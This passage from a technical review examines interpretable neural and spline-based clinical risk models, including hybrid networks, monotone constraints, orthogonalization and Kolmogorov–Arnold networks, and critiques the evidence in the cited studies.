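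This problem doesn't arise in the UTA tradition, where every curve has to run from 0 to 1 before the weight multiplies it, so doubling the weight doubles the contribution. Guo and colleagues could have produced a meaningful ranking by comparing the products αwⱼvⱼ(xⱼ) instead, for example by how much each varies across the people in the sample. Comparing the full height of each curve would work poorly for medical spending, because one person with a bill of $232,255 would determine the result. Either measure would also leave out whatever the network does with the attribute.

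Even a sound ranking of predictors wouldn't justify advice about what to treat. People who are ill spend more on care, and illness can cause depression and several of the complaints on the questionnaire. A large bill may be a sign that a patient is sick, and in that case helping to pay it wouldn't treat the illness.

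## Piecewise linear and monotone curves: equal accuracy with different shapes

In *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built their effect curves from straight segments instead of polynomials. Their model, PiLiD ("piecewise linear and deep"), is a hybrid like NN-MCDA, but it has no trade-off coefficient, so its score is the sum of a constant, the curves and the network's output.

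### Coding a value by the intervals it has passed

The analyst divides each numerical attribute's observed range into intervals of equal width. Software then replaces every value with one number per interval: 1 if the value is above the interval, 0 if it is below, and the fraction of the interval already covered if it is inside. For example, if ages run from 40 to 90 and are divided into five ten-year intervals, a patient of 67 is past the first two intervals and seven tenths of the way through the third, so her code is (1, 1, 0.7, 0, 0).

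Training finds one increment per interval, which is the amount the curve rises or falls between the interval's two ends. If the increments for age are (−0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), her age contributes

1 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.11

The same five numbers determine the whole curve. It starts at 0 at age 40, falls to −0.1 at 50 and stays there until 60, then rises to 0.2 at 70, 0.7 at 80 and 1.3 at 90.

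Entering the five coded numbers into an ordinary logistic regression gives the same kind of curve, a spline made of straight pieces, without a neural network. With one interval the curve is a single straight line, and with very many it can follow chance variation in the data. Guo and colleagues suggest 5, 10 or 15 intervals.

Intervals of equal width work badly for skewed attributes. For medical spending in the depression data, five equal intervals would each be more than $46,000 wide. Nearly everyone would fall into the first, and for them the curve would be a straight line. Choosing intervals that each hold a similar number of people would avoid this.

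### The experiment with starting weights

Neural network training usually starts from random numbers. Guo and colleagues tested whether a better starting point would give better curves. They simulated datasets with 10 to 50 attributes, using a random polynomial of degree 10 as the true curve for each attribute and adding a few interactions. One version of PiLiD started the increments from the coefficients of a linear regression on the coded values, while the other started them from random numbers. Both versions started the network part from random weights. They ran each setting 20 times, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest.

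These are some of the mean squared errors on the test data, averaged over the different numbers of attributes (lower is better):

| Size of dataset | 5 intervals, regression start | 5 intervals, random start | 20 intervals, regression start | 20 intervals, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3407 | 0.3305 | 0.3341 | 0.3428 |
| 15,000 | 0.3147 | 0.3251 | 0.3087 | 0.3275 |
| 20,000 | 0.3066 | 0.3091 | 0.3044 | 0.3055 |

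The regression start usually gave slightly more accurate predictions than the random start. The difference was not statistically significant in some settings, and with 10,000 cases and five intervals the random start had the lower error. The curves differed much more than the accuracy did. In the example that Guo and colleagues plotted, only the curves from the regression start followed the true ones.

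That example had 15,000 cases, 20 attributes and five intervals. For that size of dataset and number of intervals, the random start's average error was about 3% higher, so the plot doesn't quite show wrong curves at equal accuracy. The plot also shows averages over 20 runs. A curve that rose in half of the runs and fell in the other half could average out to flat, and a reader couldn't tell that from 20 flat curves.

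The same simulations provide better evidence that a model can be accurate even when its curves have the wrong shape. With 20,000 cases and 10 attributes, linear regression had an error of 0.3518 and a GAM 0.2976, so allowing bends helped a lot. PiLiD had an error of 0.2677 with a single interval, which makes all its curves straight lines, and 0.2657 with 20 intervals. That difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The true curves were polynomials of degree 10, so straight lines were the wrong shape, but they barely reduced accuracy because the network could model the missing bends.

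The data also help explain why starting from a regression worked. The true score was mostly a sum of separate curves, and the attributes' values were random numbers between 0 and 1. In such data, a linear regression on the coded values should come close to the right curves before the network is trained. Real patients' attributes are related to one another, so the regression could start the curves in the wrong place.

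The study's real datasets, none of them clinical, covered bike rentals, a bank's telephone marketing, spam email and the skill of computer game players. On the three with a yes-or-no outcome, PiLiD had AUCs of 0.938, 0.978 and 0.877, against 0.856, 0.923 and 0.811 for a GAM. A GAM with pairwise surfaces, the comparison missing from the depression study, reached 0.902, 0.959 and 0.856. Adding these surfaces closed more than half of the gap between the GAM and PiLiD on each dataset. PiLiD's curve for the players' age rose and then fell with every number of intervals above one that Guo and colleagues tried, which they took as a sign of robustness. But all these versions started from a regression on the same data, which may explain some of the agreement.

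### Why the predictions don't determine the curve

Suppose training ends with the curve 2x for some attribute x, and call the network's output g. Now replace the curve with −x and the network with one whose output is g + 3x:

2x + g = −x + (g + 3x)

Every patient, current or future, gets the same score as before, so AUC and calibration are identical and collecting more data wouldn't help tell the models apart. Yet a doctor looking at the plot sees the risk rise with x in one model and fall in the other.

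The replacement network needs only two extra units. One outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The first output minus the second is always x, so the network can add 3x to its final sum. A large enough network can also approximate nonlinear functions, so almost any part of an attribute's curve can move into it. The curves of a hybrid model are therefore not identifiable. NN-MCDA also has this problem, in addition to its arbitrary weights. A GAM has no network that could take over part of a curve, but part of one attribute's curve can still move into the curve of a closely related attribute.

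A penalty on large coefficients makes the training software prefer one version, but the analyst's settings decide which. Suppose the full effect of x is 2x, of which the curve takes ax and the network takes (2 − a)x. If the software minimizes

λ₁a² + λ₂(2 − a)²

the best value is a = 2λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). With equal penalties, a is 1 and the curve shows half of the effect. If the penalty on the network is nine times as heavy, a is 1.8 and the curve shows 90% of it. If the penalty on the curve is nine times as heavy, the plot shows only 10%. The predictions are the same in all three cases. PiLiD's training formula includes a general penalty of this kind on the parameters of both parts, which may favour one division of the effect without making it the right one.

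A chosen starting point works in a similar way. Training tends to stop at a good solution near where it began, so starting from a regression makes the curves more reproducible and keeps them close to the regression's. If the regression's curves are misleading, PiLiD's probably will be too. To settle the question, researchers have to decide what belongs in the curve and then remove it from the network, as orthogonalization does. They might decide, for example, that the curve should contain everything that a function of that attribute alone can express.

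### Curves that can only rise

Researchers can also narrow the choice by requiring the curve to be monotone, meaning that it never changes direction. If doctors are sure that risk never falls with age, the analyst can forbid negative increments, for instance by having the software learn a number θ and use θ² as the increment. In the example above, the first increment could then no longer be −0.1. If that increment became 0 and the others stayed the same, the 67-year-old's contribution would rise from 0.11 to 0.21.

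In a hybrid model, constraining only the curve to rise isn't enough. If the curve is 2x and the network contains −3x, the doctor sees a rising curve, but the predicted risk falls as x increases. The constraint has to apply to the whole model, and even then different curves can give the same predictions. If the curve is 2x and the network also rises with x, moving x from the curve to the network leaves both parts rising and the predictions unchanged, but the slope on the plot changes from 2 to 1.

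The curves in UTA were already monotone. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis methods inspired by other sub-disciplines of artificial intelligence* (Martyn, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Poznań University of Technology, uses interpretable neural networks to fit models in the UTA family to large, inconsistent sets of past decisions. One of its methods builds on UTADIS, a relative of UTA that sorts options into ordered classes by their total points.

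Suppose the age increments are (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), which add up to 1.4, and those for blood pressure add up to 0.6. The analyst divides every increment by 2, the highest possible total. Age now has a maximum of 0.7 and blood pressure a maximum of 0.3, which are their weights, as in UTA. A 67-year-old patient gets 0.105 points for age. If her blood pressure adds 0.2, her total is 0.305, which puts her in the middle of three risk groups with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.6.

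For some attributes, neither higher nor lower values are always better. Martyn describes two ways to handle them, separate from the neural method. One minimizes the number of times the curve changes direction. The other adds a curve that never falls to a curve that never rises, which can produce a U shape. Only the sum of these two curves can be interpreted, because adding a rising line to the first and subtracting it from the second leaves every prediction unchanged. The thesis applies its methods to problems such as risk in nanomanufacturing and the evaluation of technology parks, so it doesn't show how well they work on patient data.

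### Guaranteeing a direction inside a network

The simplest way to guarantee a monotone curve is to restrict the signs of the weights. If every weight is zero or positive, and every unit's output rises with its input or stays level, then increasing an attribute can't lower the final score. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, object that most networks with built-in constraints are either too limited in the shapes they can produce or needlessly complicated. For example, a network with no negative weights that uses the common units that output zero for negative inputs can produce curves that get steeper but none that level off. It couldn't represent a risk that rises through middle age and then plateaus.

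In their own method, Nolte and colleagues limit how steep the network can be by scaling down the weights in each layer, so that one more unit of any attribute changes the network's output by at most λ. They then add λx to the output for every attribute x that should only raise it. If λ is 2, the network's slope lies between −2 and 2, and after adding 2x the total slope lies between 0 and 4. The output therefore never falls as x rises, even at values no patient in the data had. Ordinary units, which set negative inputs to zero, often can't reach the steepness limit, so the method uses units that sort their inputs instead.

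A simulation with one attribute compared monotone and unrestricted networks, each type trained from 10 random starting points. Beyond the range of the data, the unrestricted networks behaved unpredictably, while the output of the monotone networks never fell. On a small heart disease dataset with 13 attributes, the new monotone method classified 89.6% of patients correctly, compared with 86% for an earlier monotone method. Since both methods were monotone, this comparison doesn't show how the constraint itself affected accuracy.

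### Clinical models with and without the constraint

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, did make that comparison, using records of 299 patients with heart failure. They started with a neural additive model, so there was no unrestricted network to absorb part of an effect. During training they penalized any curve that sloped the wrong way at a grid of test points, and increased the penalty until no violations remained. This is simpler than limiting the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the curves slope the right way between the grid points.

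The AUC was 0.870 for an unrestricted network, 0.898 for the neural additive model and 0.906 for its monotone version. With so few patients, the 0.008 difference between the two additive models is probably noise. The study included neither logistic regression nor a conventional GAM. The constraints changed the estimated effects more visibly than the accuracy. Without them, high blood pressure and diabetes appeared to improve survival, and smoking looked more dangerous than either. The constraints required all three to be harmful, and smoking to be the least harmful. These risk factors are yes-or-no variables, so each "curve" is a single step.

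Chen and Ye treat the original pattern as an error, which it may well be in such a small dataset. But a badly failing heart may be unable to keep blood pressure high, so patients with high pressure could have been healthier. The corrected effect agrees with general medical knowledge about blood pressure, which may not apply to people who already have heart failure.

Larger studies have used models made of many small decision trees, which aren't neural networks but raise the same issue. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival in 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. They asked five clinicians which attributes should only ever lower survival and settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). To draw each curve, they gave every test patient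 the same value of an attribute, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each value.

With 68,345 patients in the training data, the AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. The unconstrained curves for tumour stage and PSA went up and down, even at values that many patients had, while the constrained curves fell steadily or stayed level. In repeated tests on smaller samples, the constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 training patients and made no difference with 300 or more. Constraints in the wrong direction made predictions worse, so a drop in accuracy can reveal a badly wrong constraint, at least in a dataset this large.

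Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, found that monotone constraints helped slightly on patients from other hospitals. Their models are scorecards, so each attribute's curve is a series of steps, and the curve is monotone if all the steps have the same sign. Without constraints, patients with a coma score of 3, the lowest possible, had a lower predicted risk than those with a score of 6. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of patients who scored 3. Constraining a few attributes raised the AUC in the other hospitals from 0.840 to 0.844 for a scorecard with 10 attributes, and from 0.863 to 0.864 for one with 40.

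Doctors may be more willing to use a model whose effects run in the expected direction. Vallon and colleagues report that the experts in Pazzani, Mani and Shankle's *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) preferred rules that monotone constraints had made consistent with medical knowledge, and that these rules performed no worse. In their own experiment, Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians bar charts of what had driven two models' predictions for the same patient. The more the two charts differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained model (p = 0.031). This is useful evidence about acceptance, but it doesn't show that the constrained model was right, since the constraints came from what clinicians already believed.

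### When the risk really does fall

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, used tree-based models to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. Raising a patient's tumour stage by one level lowered the unconstrained model's predicted risk in 74% of cases, and adding carcinoma in situ, a flat, aggressive type of tumour, lowered it in 90%. Logistic regression had the same problem, with a negative coefficient for carcinoma in situ in all 50 rounds of testing and for stage in 41.

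For tumour stage, the models reproduced a real pattern in the data. The cancer returned in 45% of patients at the earliest stage, Ta, but in only 28% at the next, T1. Abbas and colleagues think this is probably because patients with more advanced tumours received more intensive treatment, though they couldn't test this directly. Their model also predicted a lower risk when tumours were added in about 20% of cases, even though recurrence rose with the number of tumours in the raw data. A monotone constraint removes both the fall with tumour number, which looks like noise, and the fall with stage, which reflects what happened to these patients.

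The constraint on stage didn't produce a rising effect either. When the best-fitting increments are all negative, the best increments the constraint allows are usually zero. Stage dropped to 17th of 18 attributes in importance, and the model relied on other attributes instead. The constrained model's AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 without constraints and 0.713 for logistic regression, and neither difference was statistically significant. So a constraint that contradicted the data didn't noticeably reduce accuracy here, unlike in the much larger prostate study.

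Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect, because hospitals may treat patients differently in future. That seems reasonable where treatment is likely to change. But both models had an AUC of 0.721 on hospitals left out of the training data, so the constraint brought no measurable advantage there. If treatment stays the same, the lower recurrence at stage T1 is useful for planning check-ups, but it would be a very bad reason to treat those patients less.

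A wrong constraint can do more damage when the risk is U-shaped. Suppose very low blood glucose adds 0.7 to the log-odds of death, normal glucose adds 0 and high glucose adds 0.6, and that 5%, 75% and 20% of patients are in these groups. If the curve may only rise, a least-squares fit has to give the low and normal groups the same value, their weighted average:

(0.05 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0) / 0.80 ≈ 0.04

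For a patient whose risk would be 10% with normal glucose, very low glucose should raise it to about 18%, but the monotone model predicts 10.4%. The error affects only one patient in 20, so the AUC may hardly change, but these patients most need attention. Zhu and colleagues left glucose unconstrained in their intensive care scorecard, which adds 7 points for the lowest readings, none for readings between 63 and 106, and 6 for readings above 139.

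## Spline curves inside neural models

Even when a hybrid model's curves are forced to rise or fall, their shape isn't fixed, because the network can still account for part of each attribute's effect. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) presents a model that removes that part from the network during training. The model combines straight lines and splines, which a reader can plot, with a deep network that can receive the same attributes or other data, such as images and text. *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021) describes software for fitting such models.

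### Removing the curve's share from the network

A spline can be written as a weighted sum of fixed curves called basis functions, so fitting it means finding the weights. This makes it possible to list everything that the structured terms could express and to subtract it from the network. The procedure is called orthogonalization:

1. For every patient, the software calculates the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. An ordinary network would weight these numbers and add them up to get its contribution to the score.
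2. The software also builds a table, X, with one row per patient. Its columns are a constant, each attribute with a straight-line effect, and each basis function of each spline.
3. It fits a linear regression of each hidden output on the columns of X and keeps only the residuals, the part that the regression can't reproduce.
4. The model weights these residuals and adds them to the structured terms.

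If Û stands for the hidden outputs and Ũ for the residuals, then

Ũ = Û − X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀÛ

score = Xw + Ũγ

where training adjusts the weights w and γ. No weighted sum of the residuals is correlated with any column of X, so the structured terms have to supply every straight line and spline in the score.

Suppose three patients have the values −1, 0 and 1 for an attribute x, and a hidden output is −2, −1 and 3. The best straight line through these outputs is 2.5x. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which have no upward or downward trend. If the removed trend is needed to fit the outcomes, training has to restore it through the weight of x, where the reader can see it. If X also had a column for x², a parabola would pass through all three points, and subtracting it would reduce the network's output to zero for all three patients. Rügamer and colleagues accept that the model is simply an additive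 model when the structured terms have too many columns for the number of patients.

The resulting curve is unique, but it is an average over the patients in the data and may not describe any particular patient. Suppose the log-odds are higher by 1 only in patients who are both old and low in albumin. If half of the patients have low albumin, regardless of age, orthogonalization assigns old age an effect of 0.5 and leaves the rest of the interaction to the network. But old age adds 1 for patients with low albumin and nothing for the others. In a hospital where only a fifth have low albumin, old age would get an effect of 0.2. Orthogonalization also doesn't decide how two closely related attributes should share an effect, because both are in X.

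Rügamer and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 1,500 cases and ten attributes. The estimated curves followed the true ones except when the noise was overwhelming. But the interaction the network had to learn was the product of all ten attributes, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. This product is almost always close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.1 for the weakest noise they added to a continuous outcome. The network therefore had practically nothing to learn, and the attributes were independent of one another. The test shows that the network doesn't distort the curves in these easy conditions, but not how accurate the curves are when interactions are strong.

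### Stroke patients: brain scans beside clinical attributes

In *Deep transformation models for functional outcome prediction after acute ischemic stroke*, Herzog, Kook and colleagues (2022) applied a closely related model to 407 patients at the University Hospital Zurich, of whom 295 had had a stroke and 112 a transient attack without lasting damage. The outcome was disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Seventy-five patients had an unfavourable outcome (a score of 3 or more).

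The log-odds of a score no worse than k are

θₖ − η(scan) − β₁x₁ − β₂x₂ − …

Each level k has its own constant θₖ. Each clinical attribute has a coefficient β, as in logistic regression, and a neural network calculates η from a three-dimensional brain scan. The model adds the network's output without orthogonalizing it. Rügamer and colleagues also skip that step when a network's inputs don't appear among the structured terms.

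However, a brain scan contains information about age. Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, mapped which regions of the scans influenced the predictions for the same patients. When the model had only the scans, the maps for unfavourable outcomes highlighted frontal regions associated with age. These regions disappeared from the maps once age was a separate input. The age coefficient in the combined model therefore describes what age adds to the information the network extracts from the scan. In the 2022 study, adding the scans changed the coefficients only slightly, so this made little difference in practice.

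Adding the scans also made little difference to accuracy. In the later study, the AUC was 0.714 for scans alone, 0.809 for a logistic regression on the clinical attributes, and 0.812 for the combined model. The last two have 95% intervals about 0.12 wide. The logistic regression had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (0.368 against 0.384; lower is better), a measure that also penalizes badly calibrated risks. Herzog and colleagues had already concluded in 2022 that there was no convincing evidence for combining the two kinds of data. They still see potential for such models in clinical decisions, but for these patients a doctor could use the plain regression with little or no loss of accuracy.

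The 2022 study also compared two age curves, one from a small neural network that received only age and one from a GAM with penalized splines. Both were flat up to about 75 and then rose towards worse outcomes. The GAM's 95% band was wide enough to contain a straight line, so the curves don't establish 75 as a threshold for doctors to use. Herzog and colleagues also refitted the neural network to 50 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the patients, and plotted all 50 curves. They concluded that there was no evidence against a straight-line effect. The GAM had already given them the shape and its uncertainty, and its curve was smooth, while the network's was made of straight pieces.

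Herzog and colleagues' intervals for the other coefficients are less convincing. For the models with scans, they resampled the estimates from 30 fits, five for each of six random splits of the data, without refitting the models. Any two training sets share about 80% of their patients, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Splines on every connection

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), a design introduced in 2024, replaces the single weight on each connection of an ordinary network with an adjustable curve, usually a spline. Each unit only adds up the outputs of its incoming curves.

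With a single layer, the log-odds are a constant plus φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …, which is a GAM. Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*, call this version the Kolmogorov–Arnold additive model (KAAM) and point out the equivalence themselves. With two layers, the model first adds curves of the attributes and then applies further curves to the sums:

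ψ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + φ₁₂(x₂) + …) + ψ₂(φ₂₁(x₁) + φ₂₂(x₂) + …) + …

Suppose a network has one sum, x₁ + x₂, and the outer curve squares it, giving x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when x₂ is 0 and 5 when x₂ is 2, so no single curve can show the effect of x₁. A reader can still plot every spline, but a network with eight attributes and five sums has 45 splines, 40 inner and five outer. Each inner spline shows an attribute's contribution to an intermediate sum, and a larger sum can raise or lower the risk depending on the outer curve.

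Depth lets a KAN find interactions that nobody specified. *KAPLAN* (Boulitsakis Logothetis, Wood and Liò, 2026) compared a survival KAN with GAMs on simulated datasets of 512 to 65,536 cases. When the true effects were additive, both methods came steadily closer to the true survival probabilities as the data grew. When two attributes interacted, or an attribute's effect changed over time, the GAM stopped improving but the KAN continued to improve. A GAM could also represent these interactions with a surface for the relevant pair, but the analyst would have to include that surface. *KAPLAN* also reports that its model matched or outperformed established survival methods on six clinical datasets.

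### Six datasets and a logistic regression

Almodóvar and colleagues tested KAAM on six public health datasets, together with Logistic-KAN, which can have additional layers. These are their AUCs:

| Outcome | Logistic regression | KAAM | Logistic-KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes, survey data (3 classes) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, hospital data (3 classes) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
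| Obesity (7 classes) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obesity (yes or no) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The spline models clearly outperformed logistic regression only when sorting people into seven obesity classes, where KAAM classified 95% of people correctly and logistic regression 70%. Logistic regression did better on the diabetes survey, the most precise comparison in the study. The 95% intervals there are about 0.01 wide, which suggests a test on tens of thousands of people, although the study lists a sample of 1,000.

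Almodóvar and colleagues summarized the results by giving each model 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, then averaging these scores. Across all measures, Logistic-KAN scored highest with 0.71, followed by KAAM with 0.63, while logistic regression scored 0.43. On AUC alone, logistic regression scored highest, with 0.75 against 0.72 and 0.67. The other measures, such as accuracy and recall, count patients whose predicted risk is on the correct side of a cut-off, so they depend on the size of the predicted risks as well as on how the model ranks patients.

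The comparison leaves out a GAM with penalized splines and a logistic regression with splines, the two models that would matter most. It includes a neural additive model, but on the heart data that model had an AUC of 0.38, worse than chance, and identified no one with heart disease. An ordinary neural network failed in the same way. Training evidently went wrong, so these figures are not useful for judging KAAM's advantage over other neural models.

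The heart results are consistent with a test set of 200 people, 21 of whom had heart disease. At a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, KAAM found 18 of the 21 and logistic regression found 17. KAAM put 51 people above the cut-off, but only 35% of them had the disease, whereas more than half would have had it if the model were calibrated.

The likely cause is class balancing, one of the settings the researchers tuned. It gives the smaller group extra weight in training so that both groups count equally. With heart disease in 9.4% of people, this raises the log-odds by roughly log(90.6/9.4), or 2.26. Undoing that shift would lower the predicted risks of two of their example patients from 25% to about 3% and from 81% to about 31%. Most of the shift is in the model's constant term, so the curves could be reasonable even though the percentages shown to doctors are far too high.

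Almodóvar and colleagues demonstrate many of their plots on the hospital diabetes data, where KAAM's AUC was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.60). The model may therefore predict no better than chance, but a doctor couldn't tell this from its detailed curves alone. The published formulas also contain expressions such as log(8.436 × race + 2.158), which treat race as a quantity, so the shape of the race curve depends on the arbitrary order in which the categories were coded.

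They also suggest that clinicians use the model for what-if questions, such as what would happen if a patient stopped smoking. But the outcome in the heart data is whether the person has already had heart disease or a heart attack, which nothing the patient changes now could affect.

### Knots, grids and sparse data

KAN software places a spline's knots on a grid. A spline with G intervals and polynomial pieces of degree k has G + k coefficients, so a cubic spline with five intervals has eight. Almodóvar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of intervals and the degree, each from 1, 3 or 5. With one interval, the spline is an ordinary polynomial over the whole range.

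More knots let a curve follow a sudden rise but leave fewer patients for estimating each piece. If an analyst estimates the log-odds separately in each interval, the standard error is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a is the number of patients in the interval who had the outcome and b is the number who didn't. With 20 outcomes among 200 patients, the standard error is 0.24, and the true odds could plausibly be 1.6 times higher or lower than the estimate. With one outcome among ten patients, it is 1.05, and the true odds could plausibly be eight times higher or lower. A spline is somewhat more precise because neighbouring pieces have to join smoothly, but its ends can still be very uncertain even when the middle is precise.

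In the theory that Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues developed for their model, the number of knots grows much more slowly than the number of patients. It grows as n^(1/(2r+1)), where n is the number of patients and r measures the smoothness of the true curves. If r is 2, the number of knots doubles when the number of patients grows 32-fold.

With penalized splines, the exact number of knots matters less, because a penalty on wiggliness limits how much the curve bends. GAM software can choose the strength of this penalty separately for each curve. Rügamer and colleagues use the same kind of penalty inside their networks, because without it they mostly got rough curves or had trouble getting training to converge. By default, though, they allow every curve the same flexibility, even when one effect is nearly straight and another bends sharply.

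KAAM has an L1 penalty, which normally discourages large coefficients, whereas a wiggliness penalty discourages bends. The choice of penalty matters most where there are few patients, because there it largely determines the curve's shape. A strong wiggliness penalty continues the curve as a straight line, so risk may appear to keep climbing in the very old. Risk may instead appear to fall again in these patients if the penalty is on coefficient size, because this pulls the curve towards zero.

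The formula that Almodóvar and colleagues give for heart disease shows how hard such a shape can be to judge. They replaced each spline with simple functions, which left the AUC at 0.91. Age became the sum of two sine waves that nearly coincide, so together they are close to a single wave:

2.24 × sin(0.795 × age + 0.58)

Here age is measured in standard deviations from the mean. Its contribution rises from −1.9 at two standard deviations below the mean to 2.24 at 1.25 above it, then starts to fall. The fall might be real, or it might only reflect the shape of a sine wave, which has to turn down at some point. An uncertainty band would help a reader judge which is more likely, but Almodóvar and colleagues give intervals only for the performance scores and leave uncertainty to future work.

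### What the network adds to a spline GAM

When KAAM and a penalized-spline GAM each have one spline per attribute, they differ only in how the software fits them. Almodóvar and colleagues criticize classical GAMs for using training methods that can't use gradients. This criticism applies to GAMs built from decision trees, but penalized splines can be fitted with gradients because their measure of fit changes smoothly with every coefficient. Pendyala and Venkatachalam, in *The Effectiveness of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks in the Healthcare Domain*, report better accuracy for KANs than for conventional neural networks, but this doesn't show whether KANs are more accurate than GAMs.

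Rügamer and colleagues used simulated data to compare neural fitting with classical software for additive models. The neural version estimated the effects more accurately than gamlss, an established package, in eight of twelve settings and less accurately in the other four. It was also more dependable when there were only 300 cases for 75 straight-line effects and a dozen curves. None of the outcomes was yes-or-no, but the result suggests that neural training doesn't have to make the curves worse.

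The GAM is still easier to justify for a modest table of clinical attributes. It produces the same kind of curve, with smoothing chosen from the data and an uncertainty band. In the stroke study, it gave the same age curve as the network. Chang similarly argues for additive logistic models as a middle ground between straight-line regression and opaque classifiers.

The best argument for the neural version is that it can fit scans, text and unplanned interactions together with the curves. Orthogonalization also helps the analyst check whether these additions are needed. Because it makes the network's part uncorrelated with the structured part, the variance of the total score in the training data equals the sum of their variances. If the structured part has a variance of 1.8 and the network's part has a variance of 0.2, the curves account for 90% of the variation in the score. Unlike NN-MCDA's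 trade-off coefficient, this percentage doesn't change when someone rescales the parts. If the network's share is tiny and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy on new patients, the analyst can use the GAM.

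## Mortality after surgery: one small network per attribute

If the unrestricted network in a hybrid model adds nothing, the model is just a sum of curves. Splines can produce these curves, but so can a small neural network for each attribute. Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) used such networks in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network* to estimate, at the end of an operation, the patient's probability of dying in hospital.

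### How the separate networks form one model

The score has the form of any GAM, a constant plus one curve per attribute on the log-odds scale. In the version that Lee and colleagues settled on, the curve for a continuous attribute x is

f(x) = w × tanh(c + v₁ tanh(a₁x + b₁) + … + v₅₀ tanh(a₅₀x + b₅₀))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Each of the 50 hidden units shifts and stretches this curve, and the network adds the results. Two units are enough to make a dip. For example, tanh(x − 2) − tanh(x + 2) is almost zero at x = −5 and x = 5 and about −1.9 at x = 0. The outer tanh keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, and the weight w sets how much that output counts. Far outside the range of the data, the network's curve levels off because every S does, while a straight line in logistic regression keeps climbing. Each yes-or-no attribute gets a single coefficient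 instead of a network.

The network for age receives only age, so it can't absorb part of another attribute's effect through an interaction, as the shared network in a hybrid model can. But the software trains all the networks together. After each batch of patients, it compares the predicted risks with the outcomes and adjusts every network to reduce the error, so each curve describes what its attribute adds to the others. If researchers trained the age network alone, its curve would also include the risk from illnesses that come with age, and adding it to a curve for illness would count some of that risk twice.

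Lee and colleagues trace the idea of using one small network per attribute to a 1999 conference paper by Potts on generalized additive neural networks. Twenty years later Brás-Geraldes and colleagues used such a model with 19 attributes to predict deaths in intensive care, with an AUC of 0.83. They also made the link function, which turns the total score into a probability, adjustable rather than fixed. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues published the neural additive model, a version with special units for sudden jumps. Researchers can now fit such models with ready-made software such as the Python package *dnamite* (2025).

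These models are GAMs, so they have no obvious reason to predict better than a GAM with splines. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, nevertheless says they have an advantage over regression and sparse GAMs, which it attributes to the power of neural networks. In the heart transplant study, *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, the GAM predicted better, with an AUC of 0.645 compared with 0.615 for the neural additive model. The researchers trained both models on the same 22 attributes and tested them on 9,255 later patients, of whom 859 died within a year. Both models had one curve per attribute, so the difference must come from how the software fitted the curves.

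### A test with 87 deaths

Lee and colleagues used records of 59,985 operations under general anaesthesia at the UCLA Medical Center between 2013 and 2016. They trained on a random 80%, which included 389 deaths, and tested on the remaining 11,997 patients, of whom 87 died. The attributes covered the patient's condition before surgery; vital signs, drugs and fluids during surgery; and the length of the anaesthetic. One version of the model also used 33 codes for the type of procedure. Coders assign these after the operation, so they wouldn't be available for an immediate prediction.

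Each curve has about 150 adjustable numbers, so the roughly 50 continuous attributes require about 7,500 in total, compared with fewer than 90 coefficients in the logistic regression. To stop so many numbers from fitting chance patterns, Lee and colleagues switched off a random half of the units at each training step and penalized large weights. They tried networks with one to four hidden layers, and one layer did best in cross-validation.

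| Inputs | Model | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With procedure codes | Separate networks | 0.921 (0.895–0.95) | 0.176 (0.109–0.26) |
| With procedure codes | Logistic regression | 0.912 (0.879–0.94) | 0.207 (0.127–0.30) |
| Without procedure codes | Separate networks | 0.912 (0.883–0.94) | 0.197 (0.124–0.29) |
| Without procedure codes | Logistic regression | 0.906 (0.873–0.94) | 0.217 (0.136–0.31) |

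The networks had a higher AUC than logistic regression but a lower average precision, with or without the codes. Neither difference means much with 87 deaths. If one patient who died moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUC would rise by 1/87, or 0.011, more than the 0.009 gap between the two models with codes.

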